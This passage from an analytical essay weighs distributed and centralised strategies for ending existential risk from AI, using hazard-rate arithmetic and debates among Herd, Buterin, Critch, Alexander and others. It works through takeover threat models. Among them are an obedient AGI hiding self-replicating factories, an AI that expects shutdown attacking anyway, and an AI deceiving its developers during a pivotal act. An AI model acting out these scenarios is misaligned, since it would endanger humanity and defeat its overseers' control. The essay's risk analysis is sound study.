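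The other plans prescribe less. Wide access clearly requires AI developers to release their models, but it prescribes little for anyone else. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal essay on OpenAI's blog, Dean Ball (2026) wants a "right balance of power" in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest. Ball thinks a few serious risks require collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible. A government could accept all of this and still not know whether to build more AI, share it or restrict it.

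### How would anyone know it had worked?

Existential security is hard to observe. Ten years without a catastrophe would be likely even if the risk were 1 percent a year, so a quiet decade could not show that the danger was over. Any plan has this problem, but inspectors enforcing a moratorium could at least look for forbidden data centers. Under a distributed exit, people would have to judge whether thousands of separate defenses were good enough together, even against attacks nobody had tried.

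Supporters often describe success by the outcomes it excludes. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news outlet, Buterin said in February 2026 that he wants a future in which AI does not push everyone into "retirement" and authoritarian structures do not permanently strip people of power. Ball likewise rules out a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, and one in which individuals lack broad access to AI. These criteria are useful for identifying failure, but a world that meets them this year could still violate them the next.

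*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* comes closer to defining an end state. It proposes using AI to improve public reasoning, coordination and the steering of institutions until society passes a threshold beyond which it can largely eliminate the existential risks it creates. A commenter doubted that such a threshold exists, because improving these abilities is an endless task. The author agreed that a more feasible goal is a tipping point after which society can keep solving new problems as they arise, but nobody in the exchange explained how to measure it.

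Ammann gives a fuller description of a distributed end state. Coalitions of people and AIs would make deals that benefit some members and leave none worse off, then spend part of the gains on defense. Over time, attacking a coalition should become less attractive, joining it more attractive, and cheating on it harder. Researchers could try to track those trends. Ammann says the proposal is not a full plan, might not help if AI advances very fast, and would fail against an actor with a decisive strategic advantage.

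Supporters of a distributed plan could also commit to tests in advance. They might require, for example, that ordinary buildings cut the spread of a harmless test particle by a set amount, or that independent teams with the best available AI repeatedly fail to break into power grids. Failure would show that the plan had not yet succeeded, though such tests could not prove existential security.

### Do the criteria assume a planner?

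A supporter of distributed plans could object that the criteria are biased toward plans in which one leader chooses a goal and gives orders, whereas many successful systems have no one in charge. Buterin offers some support for this in *d/acc*. He warns that central planning gives control to elites who may abuse it, and that it often fits present conditions too closely. He sees the second flaw in SB-1047, a California bill that would have covered AI models costing over $100 million to train. Soon afterward, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

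The objection has some force. Convergence Analysis addresses its advice on defensive acceleration mainly to governments, which may make a plan without central direction look less complete than it is. Also, nobody can write a conditional plan for a scenario nobody has imagined, and many independent builders may adapt to surprises better than one authority.

But the criteria don't require a planner. Nobody plans a large city's bread supply, yet an economist can explain why bakers keep baking and what would make them stop. A distributed exit needs the same kind of explanation for why people will keep building defenses and why powerful actors will keep restraining one another. It also has less room for trial and error than the bread supply, because an existential catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

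### Theory, component or hedge

One way to classify a plan is to ask whether the world would be secure if everything in the plan went well. The world would be secure if defense stayed ahead in every important domain, so d/acc is a conditional theory of victory, though its strategy is incomplete. Wide access could succeed completely and still leave the world in danger, because attackers would have the same models as everyone else. A balance of power could prevent any state or company from dominating but still fail to stop a terrorist group or a misaligned AI. Both are better understood as possible parts of a theory of victory.

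A hedge is a measure that is useful mainly if the preferred plan fails. The same measure can be part of one plan and a hedge for another. Air filters, for example, are part of d/acc, and they would also protect people if a moratorium collapsed and someone used AI to design a virus.

When no theory of victory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis suggests favoring measures that support several of them. Air filters and secure software fit that description, but openly releasing the most powerful models does not, because no one could recall the copies under a later moratorium.

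## Must the risk be ended, or is it enough to keep it low forever?

Whether a distributed plan with no final step is acceptable depends partly on how the yearly risk changes over time, because a small yearly risk can add up to near-certain catastrophe or to very little total risk.

### How yearly risks add up

The hazard rate h is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. To reach year T, humanity has to get through every year until then, so its chance of survival is a product:

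S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

When the yearly hazards are small, the chance of surviving every year is close to e raised to minus their sum, so it depends almost entirely on that sum. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use a continuous version of the formula to work out the chance of surviving forever. As long as no single year is certain to bring catastrophe, that chance is above zero exactly when the hazards add up to a finite total. The hazard therefore has to shrink toward zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

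The table compares three hazards that all start at 1 percent a year.

| Cumulative risk after | 1% every year | 1%, halving every ten years | 1% divided by the year number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 100 years | 63% | 18% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | Over 99.99% | 18% | 7% |
| 1 million years | Virtually 100% | 18% | 13% |
| Forever | 100% | 18% | 100% |

At a constant annual risk of 1 percent, humanity survives for 100 years on average. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the annual risks add up to 10 percentage points in the first decade, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and the total never exceeds 20. The chance of surviving forever is then about 82 percent, or about 86 percent if the risk declines smoothly instead of dropping once a decade.

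In the last column, the hazard is 1 percent in year 1, half a percent in year 2, a third of a percent in year 3, and so on. These numbers have no finite sum, so catastrophe is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival takes about 10³⁰ years to fall to one half. For nearly 300 million years, humanity would be safer with this hazard than with the one that halves every decade, because this one drops much faster in the first few years. A plan whose yearly hazards have no finite sum can therefore still be excellent on any timescale that people plan for.

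### How low is low enough?

The philosopher Toby Ord made existential security a central goal in his book *The Precipice* (2020), which the forum post *what is existential security* quotes at length. Ord considers zero risk impossible, so he wants humanity to treat risk as a budget that must last for its entire future. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90 percent.

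He separates getting through the immediate danger from building lasting safeguards. He compares the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. D/acc's air filters and secure software could help with both, but a truce between AI-equipped rivals would help only with the first unless something made it last.

Ord's emphasis on falling risk is slightly too strict. *what is existential security* points out that a constant annual hazard can also be acceptable if it is small enough. If the universe stayed habitable for another trillion years and the hazard was 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk would be about 1 percent. Over shorter periods, the hazard can be much higher. A 90 percent chance of surviving a century allows a hazard of about 1 in 950 a year, and the same chance of surviving a million years allows about 1 in 9.5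 million.

These numbers lend some support to the view that risk management never ends. Airlines don't expect crashes to become impossible. They investigate each crash and try to make the next one less likely, and few people would call this a failure. Someone could reasonably ask why AI should be held to a higher standard.

One difference is that an airline survives its crashes, whereas a steady yearly risk large enough to notice would sooner or later end in extinction. A plan therefore fails if it only holds the risk at, say, half a percent a year. But people could keep managing risk forever and still have existential security, provided that the yearly risks added up to a small total over all future years.

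The standard in Convergence Analysis's theory of victory is an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, which is looser than it sounds. If the hazard is constant, an expected time to failure of 1,000 years still means a risk of about 9.5 percent per century, which few people would call negligible.

Ending the risk means making the total future risk small, while bounding it means keeping each year's hazard under some ceiling. An institution set up to end the risk may only bound it, and this applies to a central enforcer too. If a world inspectorate had a 0.1 percent chance each year of collapsing or falling into the hands of a tyrant, its total chance of failure would keep rising.

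### More actors, more chances

A distributed order has many actors who might cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are n of them, and each has an independent chance q of causing one in a given year. The year passes safely only if all of them avoid it, so the hazard is

h = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each actor's annual risk, q, is 0.01 percent, ten actors produce a total hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, while a thousand equally careful actors produce about 9.5 percent.

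*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2017) uses this model to estimate how long a civilization lasts once many people can destroy it. The median survival time is about 0.7/(nq), which is about 700 years for the ten actors above and 7 years for the thousand. If the number of actors started at ten and grew by 2 percent a year, the median would fall to about 135 years.

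Sotos counted only two people who could end technical civilization when he wrote, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He worried that biotechnology would add many more. In a database of medical research, he found nearly 180,000 people who had written five or more articles on genetic techniques over eight years. If 10,000 people gained the ability to end civilization, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the cumulative risk would reach 1 percent in about a decade. These inputs are guesses, and writing a paper on genetics is very different from building a weapon, but under the model a large group can pose a serious risk even if each member is very unlikely to act.

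Actors also differ in how dangerous they are. An appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) converts dangerous actors into an equivalent number of ordinary ones, so someone six times as likely to cause a catastrophe counts as six people. By the same method, one actor with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is as dangerous as about a hundred with a 0.01 percent chance. A reckless monopolist could therefore be worse than dozens of careful laboratories. Under this formula, concentrating power in a few actors reduces the risk only if they are not much more dangerous than the many they replace.

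In practice, q may change with n. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that choose between speed and safety. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster when it arrives. Consolidating the industry helps in some environments. Multiplying today's q by a different number of laboratories therefore doesn't give a reliable forecast, because the laboratories would behave differently.

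### When failures are linked

The formula also assumes that one actor's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. Suppose all thousand actors use the same AI model, and that in any year it fails for everyone or for no one. Each actor still has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance that at least one does so is also 0.01 percent. The chance would be highest, at 10 percent, if no two actors ever failed in the same year, so the 9.5 percent for independent actors is close to the worst case.

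Giving everyone the same model can link their failures, which is dangerous wherever safety depends on backups. If two independent safeguards each miss 1 percent of attacks, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both, but 1 in 100 does if the same flaw defeats both. Distributed plans rely on some defenders catching what others miss, so they lose much of their protection if all the defenders run the same software.

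A common cause can also raise every actor's q at once. In an arms race, for example, a laboratory that skips safety tests pressures the others to do the same. The actors would then be linked, and each would be more dangerous.

Uncertainty about q correlates the actors' risks, because the same q applies to all of them. Suppose q is equally likely to be zero or 0.02 percent, which averages 0.01 percent. If a thousand actors had independent chances of 0.01 percent, humanity would almost certainly not last a century. With the uncertainty included, its chance of lasting is about 50 percent, because the actors are harmless if q is zero, though humanity would still almost certainly not last if q is 0.02 percent. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of near-certain doom that rest on a single guessed average.

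### A dangerous state or a dangerous step

The calculations so far treat AI risk as accumulating every year. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. According to the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. An asteroid strike is a state risk for a planet that can't deflect asteroids. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a step risk.

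If most of the danger lies in building the first superintelligence, the hazard could fall by itself once someone has done it safely. Humanity would need to get through that one step, and its ability to keep the hazard low for a thousand years would not matter much.

In a distributed order, many actors may separately build a superintelligence, and each attempt adds risk. If ten laboratories each had an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of their first superintelligence, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 18 percent. If each laboratory learned enough from the previous one to halve the danger, that chance would be about 4 percent. Sharing safety methods, even between competing companies, could therefore greatly reduce the total risk.

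Some AI risks would remain even if every laboratory succeeded in making its AI well-behaved. A terrorist group might use such an AI to design a virus, and rival countries might go to war with AI weapons. These are state risks, which last as long as people have the weapons and lack a defense. A distributed exit has to deal with them as well as the risk that a laboratory fails, whereas a single winner who built superintelligence safely might prevent others from trying later.

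The distinction also affects whether a pause would help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if a dangerous technology already exists, and the hazard depends only on the level of technology, permanent stagnation keeps the hazard constant and makes long-run survival impossible. Moving to safer technology sooner reduces the total risk. But if the danger comes from development itself, as with an experiment that might go wrong, stopping eliminates the hazard. Advanced AI probably involves both kinds of danger, so neither result is enough to determine whether a pause would help.

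### Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, supports it. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges it in *High risk, low reward*.

Thorstad shows that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century, and someone can cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the reduction is worth about 16 centuries of human life at today's value. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, it is worth about a tenth of one century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the safe period begins. Thorstad compares this to a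 person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving, but if it lasts a year, the person might do better to enjoy the days that remain.

Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth. He considers the economic argument, that richer societies will buy more safety, among the best, though he doubts that governments will spend as the theory recommends.

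Thorstad argues that uniting humanity would not reduce risk enough merely by making governments care about everyone's safety instead of mainly their own people's. China and India each have over 15 percent of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. Even for a country with 5 percent, the factor would be only twenty, and Thorstad thinks the required fall in risk is far larger than that. This weakens one argument for a securing actor, though it concerns only how much governments care. A united world would also have no rivals to arm against, which might reduce risk even if its leaders cared no more than today's.

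In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks. Supporters of a distributed exit can't use that argument, because it relies on the outcome they want to avoid. They need another reason to expect the risk to fall, or they have to accept a world in which it doesn't.

His doubts show that any prediction that the hazard will fall needs an explanation, and that technology's destructive power is at least as likely to grow as to stop growing. They do not show that the hazard will stay high. They also matter less for people alive today, who have good reason to avoid dying in a catastrophe whether or not humanity has a billion years ahead of it.

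### What could make the hazard fall every year?

In a distributed order, the hazard is roughly n times q, as long as the result is small, where n is the number of dangerous actors and q is the danger each one poses. If n doubles every decade, each actor has to become half as dangerous every decade just to keep the hazard constant. For the hazard to halve every decade, as in the example with 82 percent survival, each actor would have to become a quarter as dangerous. Cheaper computing and open-weight models tend to raise n, so a distributed plan has to offset the risk it adds by spreading technology.

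Defense can reduce n, because n includes only actors whose attacks would succeed. Sotos calls this path straightforward but challenging. Against a new disease, people usually have to detect the attack, identify the agent, then invent, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold. There may also be a long series of different attacks. If a million were possible and each took a year to counter, the danger could last a million years. Permanent protections against whole classes of attack, such as air filters against airborne germs, would help more than a separate cure for each disease.

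Ord offers two further reasons for hope. Some work, such as building institutions that study existential risk, reduces the danger in many later periods, so the risk per period could fall even if effort stayed constant. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, so new threats would eventually stop appearing. Neither requires a central authority. But an institution's benefits continue only if it lasts, and nobody knows how many dangerous technologies remain to be discovered.

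Wealth might also help lower the risk. As people grow richer, they gain less from each additional luxury and have more to lose, so they should be willing to pay more for safety. Risk could then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Their 2024 version allows for exceptions, including sufficiently extreme policy failures.

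One of their examples shows how such a failure could happen. The hazard is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls with the inverse square of time as safety improves. If technology grows more slowly than time, for instance with its square root, the total risk is finite. If it grows faster than time, the total is infinite, so steady progress on safety is enough only if dangerous technology does not progress too fast.

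A larger difficulty is that the hopeful version of the model assumes a single planner who chooses how much safety to buy for everyone. In a 2019 discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that states may fund war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. This objection applies directly to a distributed order, which by definition has no common planner. The model's result might still hold if France and Germany each built defenses because they were rich and cautious, but if two rival powers spent their new wealth on AI weapons, growth could make both less safe.

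*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a less hopeful case, in which AI runs the world without any effort to reduce existential risk and faster growth increases the hazard. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by about the same amount every year and long-run survival is impossible. The absence of safety effort is an assumption of the model, not a prediction, so the result does not refute Trammell and Aschenbrenner. It shows that growth without safety spending would not be enough to ensure survival.

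A falling hazard therefore seems possible in a distributed order, but only if broad defenses spread faster than dangerous abilities, or rivals find reasons to become more careful as they become more powerful.

### Buying time

A plan that held the hazard down for a few decades could be worthwhile even if nobody can explain how the hazard would keep falling. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, humanity would have about a 55 percent chance of surviving the next 30 years. Cutting the hazard to 0.5 percent would raise that chance to about 86 percent. Those years have value for the people who live through them, even if the hazard then returns to its old level. In Thorstad's simplest model, removing all risk for some number of centuries is worth exactly that many centuries of human life, however dangerous the world is afterward.

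Delay is worth more if people use it to make the next step safer. Suppose building superintelligence today carried a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, while waiting 30 years carried a 0.1 percent chance each year, or about 3 percent in total. If research during the wait cut the risk from building it to 10 percent, the overall chance of survival would rise from 80 to about 87 percent. If research cut that risk only to 18 percent, the overall chance of survival would be slightly lower than if people had gone ahead at once.

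Keeping the risk low for a few decades is a coherent goal, but it is not a theory of victory by itself. Its supporters should be able to say what the extra time is for, such as learning to control superintelligent AI or fitting buildings with air filters, and roughly how much progress would justify the wait.

They should also avoid measures that make the later danger worse. For example, a company might release a powerful open-weight model to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly this year. That might work, but if someone later found a way to turn the model into a weapon, everyone who had downloaded it would become a dangerous actor.

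## Why do critics say the dangerous period never closes, and what is the answer?

Some critics doubt that a distributed order could keep the risk low for even a few decades. Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, argues this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Herd expects developers to do this well enough that AGIs obey human orders, and he sees the remaining danger in the people who give those orders.

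### The charge

Herd's argument, combined with a similar one by Eli Tyre, has six premises:

1. Developers learn to build AGIs that follow their owners' orders.
2. Nobody stops other people from getting such AGIs, so the number of owners keeps growing.
3. At least one way of attacking with an AGI beats every available defense.
4. An owner can prepare that attack cheaply or secretly, so others can't prevent it.
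5. The first to attack probably wins for good, so the victims can't retaliate.
6. Among a growing number of owners, someone will eventually attack.

So unless someone stops the spread, the acute risk period ends only when an attack destroys civilization or puts the attacker in permanent control.

Herd supports the second premise by considering what a pivotal act would involve if AI improved fairly slowly. The first AGI could not build tiny robots to melt the world's processors. It would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war. The people in charge might also lose their nerve. Governments would be more willing to try, but their attempts would carry a greater risk of nuclear war.

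An attacker who owns an AGI has more options. They could tell it to hide, build factories that build more factories, and use them to become more intelligent and invent new weapons. If rivals might notice, the AGI could put the factories underground or far from Earth.

Tyre, whom Herd quotes, says the argument requires conflict between powerful AIs to settle on a technology that favors either offense or superior intelligence. A technology favors superior intelligence if it lets a slightly smarter side beat a better-equipped one. Someone must also be able to develop and use the technology cheaply or quietly. Nuclear weapons favor offense but don't qualify, because they are neither cheap nor easy to build in secret.

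Tyre finds these conditions plausible because attackers choose where to attack. Suppose there were 20 independent ways to attack, and defenders had a 95 percent chance of being able to stop each one. They would have only a 36 percent chance of being able to stop all 20. An attacker who knew which attack would get through would choose it. But real attackers often don't know. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine in 2022 and still failed to take Kyiv.

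### Why good AGIs might not stop bad ones

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that even if most owners are decent, their AGIs would fail to stop the dangerous ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them with the power they would need. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

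That leaves three extreme measures. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that humans can no longer correct, or build an enormous defense system after an AGI has caused a disaster. Byrnes considers all of them unlikely.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with AGIs that have escaped human control, whereas Herd assumes that AGIs obey. A distributed plan has to answer both arguments because they cover different cases.

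*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds a legal problem. A defensive AI has to obey the law, because its owner is liable for what it does. An attacking AI can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. If the defender works like a police force, it can act only after someone breaks a law, and only on its own state's territory. If it works like an army, it can act abroad, but other states may treat that as an act of war. Defenders get some advantages in return, including lawful funding, public credibility and help from the authorities.

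### Which premises carry the argument?

The argument depends mainly on the growing number of AGI owners and on an attack that is both decisive and easy to prepare unnoticed. It depends less on the premise that AGIs are obedient, because if developers fail at alignment, the owners' intentions matter less but the world becomes more dangerous.

Herd compares the owners' situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but if everyone attacks, they all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Players who meet repeatedly can punish an attack later, but here the victims may not survive to do so.

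This comparison is too pessimistic for owners who want peace. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s, an attacker who fails loses everything, and waiting is safe only if nobody else attacks. An owner who values peace as highly as victory should then attack only if s is greater than the chance that all the others hold back. If there are four others, each with a 1 percent chance of attacking, the chance that all four hold back is 96 percent, so a peaceful owner should wait unless victory is almost certain. With 99 others, the chance that all hold back drops to 37 percent, and an attack that would probably fail can be safer than waiting.

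Peaceful owners in this example attack only out of fear, so better defenses and credible reassurance would help. Reassurance would do less to restrain an owner who wants to rule. With only four other owners, one who valued victory twice as much as peace would attack at a 48 percent chance of success.

Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* accepts that humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments. A small group with similar values might even stop the spread together. Herd points to nuclear weapons, which humanity has survived so far with only nine countries holding them. But Herd doesn't expect the arrangement to last indefinitely unless the AIs invent forms of coordination that nobody has yet proposed.

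Herd's argument is therefore strongest against plans to give everyone powerful AI. It also implies that a balance among a few governments would fail at some unknown date, but the delay could be long enough to matter.

Nearly all the premises are empirical. The number of owners depends on what AGI costs and how long the leaders stay ahead. Whether a winning attack exists, and whether anyone could prepare it in secret, depends on the engineering of particular weapons and defenses. Whether the first strike decides the outcome depends on what survives it. The last premise is partly arithmetic, because even a tiny chance of attack per owner adds up with enough owners, but the size of that chance depends on people and their circumstances. Nobody has seen a war between AGIs, so both sides of the debate must extrapolate from weaker systems and older weapons.

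### Is the attack harder than critics assume?

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* challenges the premise that some attack beats every defense. In the scenario he criticizes, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until nearly everyone is infected, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

Buterin thinks people would notice the infection before the spray. PCR tests look for known genetic sequences, but newer methods could detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment. If many places ran such detectors continuously, a virus could hardly spread worldwide unnoticed, even if it was harmless until combined with something else.

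He admits that these measures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). He doubts that either could bring a sudden and complete victory. He also expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous even with good defenses.

Buterin is more optimistic about cybersecurity, where he expects defenders to have the long-run advantage. Many experts think software will always have flaws, so the best anyone can do is fix them quickly. Buterin's case is that if developers have AI that is very good at finding flaws or proving that code is correct, they can remove the flaws before releasing a program. He expects bugs to survive where nobody has worked out exactly what a program should do, and in software where security isn't critical. But he thinks engineers could secure the few systems that keep people alive,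 provided they also verify the hardware.

*AI 2027* describes 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI that think 2,400 times as fast as humans. Buterin argues that if they could not write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

An AI might also persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin proposes giving people AIs that are loyal to them and run on their own devices, so that nobody faces a superhuman persuader alone. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He concedes that getting everyone to adopt such AIs quickly would be hard, but he thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and key programmers may be enough.

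These arguments weaken the claim that a superintelligent attacker would win easily, but they are less convincing about who gets the defenses first. An AI that can write secure code for a hospital does not help if the hospital still runs its old software when the attack comes. Buterin says he relies on the scenario's own assumption of extremely fast progress, and accepts that many of his countermeasures might be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world.

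Buterin also assumes that the attacker has a difficult goal, because he is mostly arguing against a clean annihilation of humanity. A terrorist group doesn't need to conquer anyone, and an attack that killed a fifth of the world's population would count as devastation by Bostrom's definition. An AI in a comfortable position might not risk a partial failure, as Buterin suggests, but one that expects its developers to shut it down has less to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this a "blitz" scenario, in which an AI attacks despite a poor chance of success because the alternative is certain defeat.

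The same post proposes a "single domain theorem," which holds that the whole defense fails if attackers can win in any one domain where winning is enough for takeover. Layers of imperfect protection don't help against an attack that goes around all of them.

The theorem applies only to domains where victory would be enough by itself to take over the world. Attackers might always be able to rob banks online without being able to do that. Critics therefore need to identify an attack that would be sufficient for takeover, not just show that offense wins somewhere. The post rates biology as strongly favoring offense at present and concludes that the overall balance is uncertain, so the danger could remain even if developers solved alignment.

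### Could the period close gradually?

Even if attackers have the advantage when AGI arrives, they may lose it later. Software is the clearest example. A program has a limited number of flaws, and Buterin expects an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder to discover many of them. Once developers have similar tools, they can find the remaining flaws first. The danger would therefore rise and then fall without anyone taking charge. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in thirty, because people would have more time to prepare.

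The dangerous period is hard to close because protection has to arrive against every serious kind of attack. Suppose secure software took 5 years to spread, clean indoor air 15, and protection against tiny armed drones 30. Attackers could still use drones for the last 15 years, so the average level of protection would be a poor measure of the remaining risk. The earlier measures would still be worthwhile, since fewer people might be able to build armed drones than to break into a computer.

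New discoveries can also bring back a danger that people thought had passed. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, December 3, 2026) reports that, after recent advances, American security agencies and eight large companies, including Google and Anthropic, are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attack by quantum computers. Mowshowitz warns that AI will produce capabilities nobody considered in advance, some with frightening consequences.

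This episode supports the critics' view that even a defense as widely trusted as encryption can fail with little warning. It also supports the other side, because defenders already had replacement methods and competing companies issued a joint warning. But the replacement may not happen fast enough, and it can't protect old messages that someone has already copied and can now decrypt.

Herd's hidden factories are a harder problem for this answer, because protecting known targets doesn't limit how strong a hidden attacker can become. Suppose the attacker's industry starts at a millionth the size of the defenders'. If it doubled every month while theirs doubled every year, it would catch up in about 22 months. It would never catch up if both grew at the same rate.

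Herd fears that ruthless owners will act while better ones hope for peace. The defenders would need either to grow quickly themselves or to detect the attacker early. Detection on Earth may be feasible because large factories need energy and give off heat, but defenders would have to watch far more than their own buildings.

### Is seeking sole control worse?

Defenders of a distributed exit can also concede much of the criticism that the dangerous period never closes, but reply that trying to take sole control would be more dangerous. Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* gives reasons to expect trouble long before anyone carries out such a plan.

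A laboratory that planned to shut down every other project would frighten its rivals, divide its own staff, and make outside institutions reluctant to cooperate with it. If it then built a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before its rivals could stop it or prepare their defenses. It would also have to trust that AI to carry out an invasive attack on other people's property, even though the AI might be deceiving it.

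Critch does accept part of the case for a pivotal act, agreeing that if the world lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction. Critch also wants humanity to develop ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, and objects only to AGI developers planning to do it. This position supports moving the power to intervene away from laboratories, but it doesn't show that the world could do without that power.

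One reader questioned whether other AI projects would have to stop, a premise that Critch accepts. The reader argued that the leading safe AI could help people survive even if those projects continued, by distributing vaccines, deterring attacks and arranging compromises. The reader later acknowledged a major weakness in this argument, that the time and money spent on safety might let less cautious projects overtake the safe one.

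A newer version of the dispute began when Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" in 2026. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness," is the view that companies, employees and countries worried about AI should stop building it even if others continue. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander most wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, and fears that unilateral withdrawal would ruin it.

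In Plan C, as Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, safety-minded companies first widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and work on making one AI safe. They then release it at the last possible moment before their competitors catch up.

Buterin's objection draws on Alexander's earlier distinction between violence, a "symmetric weapon" that works equally well for good and bad people, and honest argument, which favors whoever is right. Buterin regards Plan C as the opposite of what Alexander used to defend. Many people in a conflict sincerely believe they are the good side, so a rule that lets the good side seize a lead also encourages everyone else to try.

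According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin adds that several laboratories following Plan C could end up racing one another. Even if all of them wanted to protect the public, each might see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports a further concern that national plans to share AI's wealth could leave most people outside the leading countries with no legal claim to any of it.

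Alexander's reply appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies may fail to agree on one, but denies that the better side should then surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

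Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger of the race itself. In one of Pace's alternatives, drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group arms itself to do so first and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another alternative, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, so a country that builds up its arsenal to get ahead of a rival adds to the danger for everyone.

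Pace's nuclear example is a good correction, because Ukraine's defense doesn't threaten to kill everyone on Earth, while a superintelligence built in a hurry might. But the Mexican example depends on a government with authority over both groups. The United States has that authority over its own laboratories, but no one has it over both the United States and China. Buterin and Pace give strong reasons not to join the race, but Alexander's worry about what the remaining competitors would do still needs an answer.

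Part of that answer is to ask what would happen if everyone followed the same plan. All countries would be safer if they all installed air filters and secured their power stations, but they would end up in a race if they all tried to gain a decisive lead. Buterin's defensive technologies pass this test easily, but giving everyone the most powerful open-weight models may not.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin also argues that a single dominant AI would remove the countermeasures people would need if it turned out to be misaligned. This is a serious drawback of sole control, but the argument only compares two dangerous courses. If a monopoly had a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a distributed order had a 30 percent chance, the distributed order would be the better choice but still very far from existential security.

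### A bridge to something else

A distributed order might not need to last forever if people used it to reach a safer arrangement. Herd hopes for a version of this in which the first governments with AGI see how dangerous further spread would be, declare a global moratorium, and share the benefits of AGI widely enough for other countries to accept it. They would use their AGIs to enforce the moratorium and to work out how to build a superintelligence that acts on good values of its own. That superintelligence would eventually take over enforcement.

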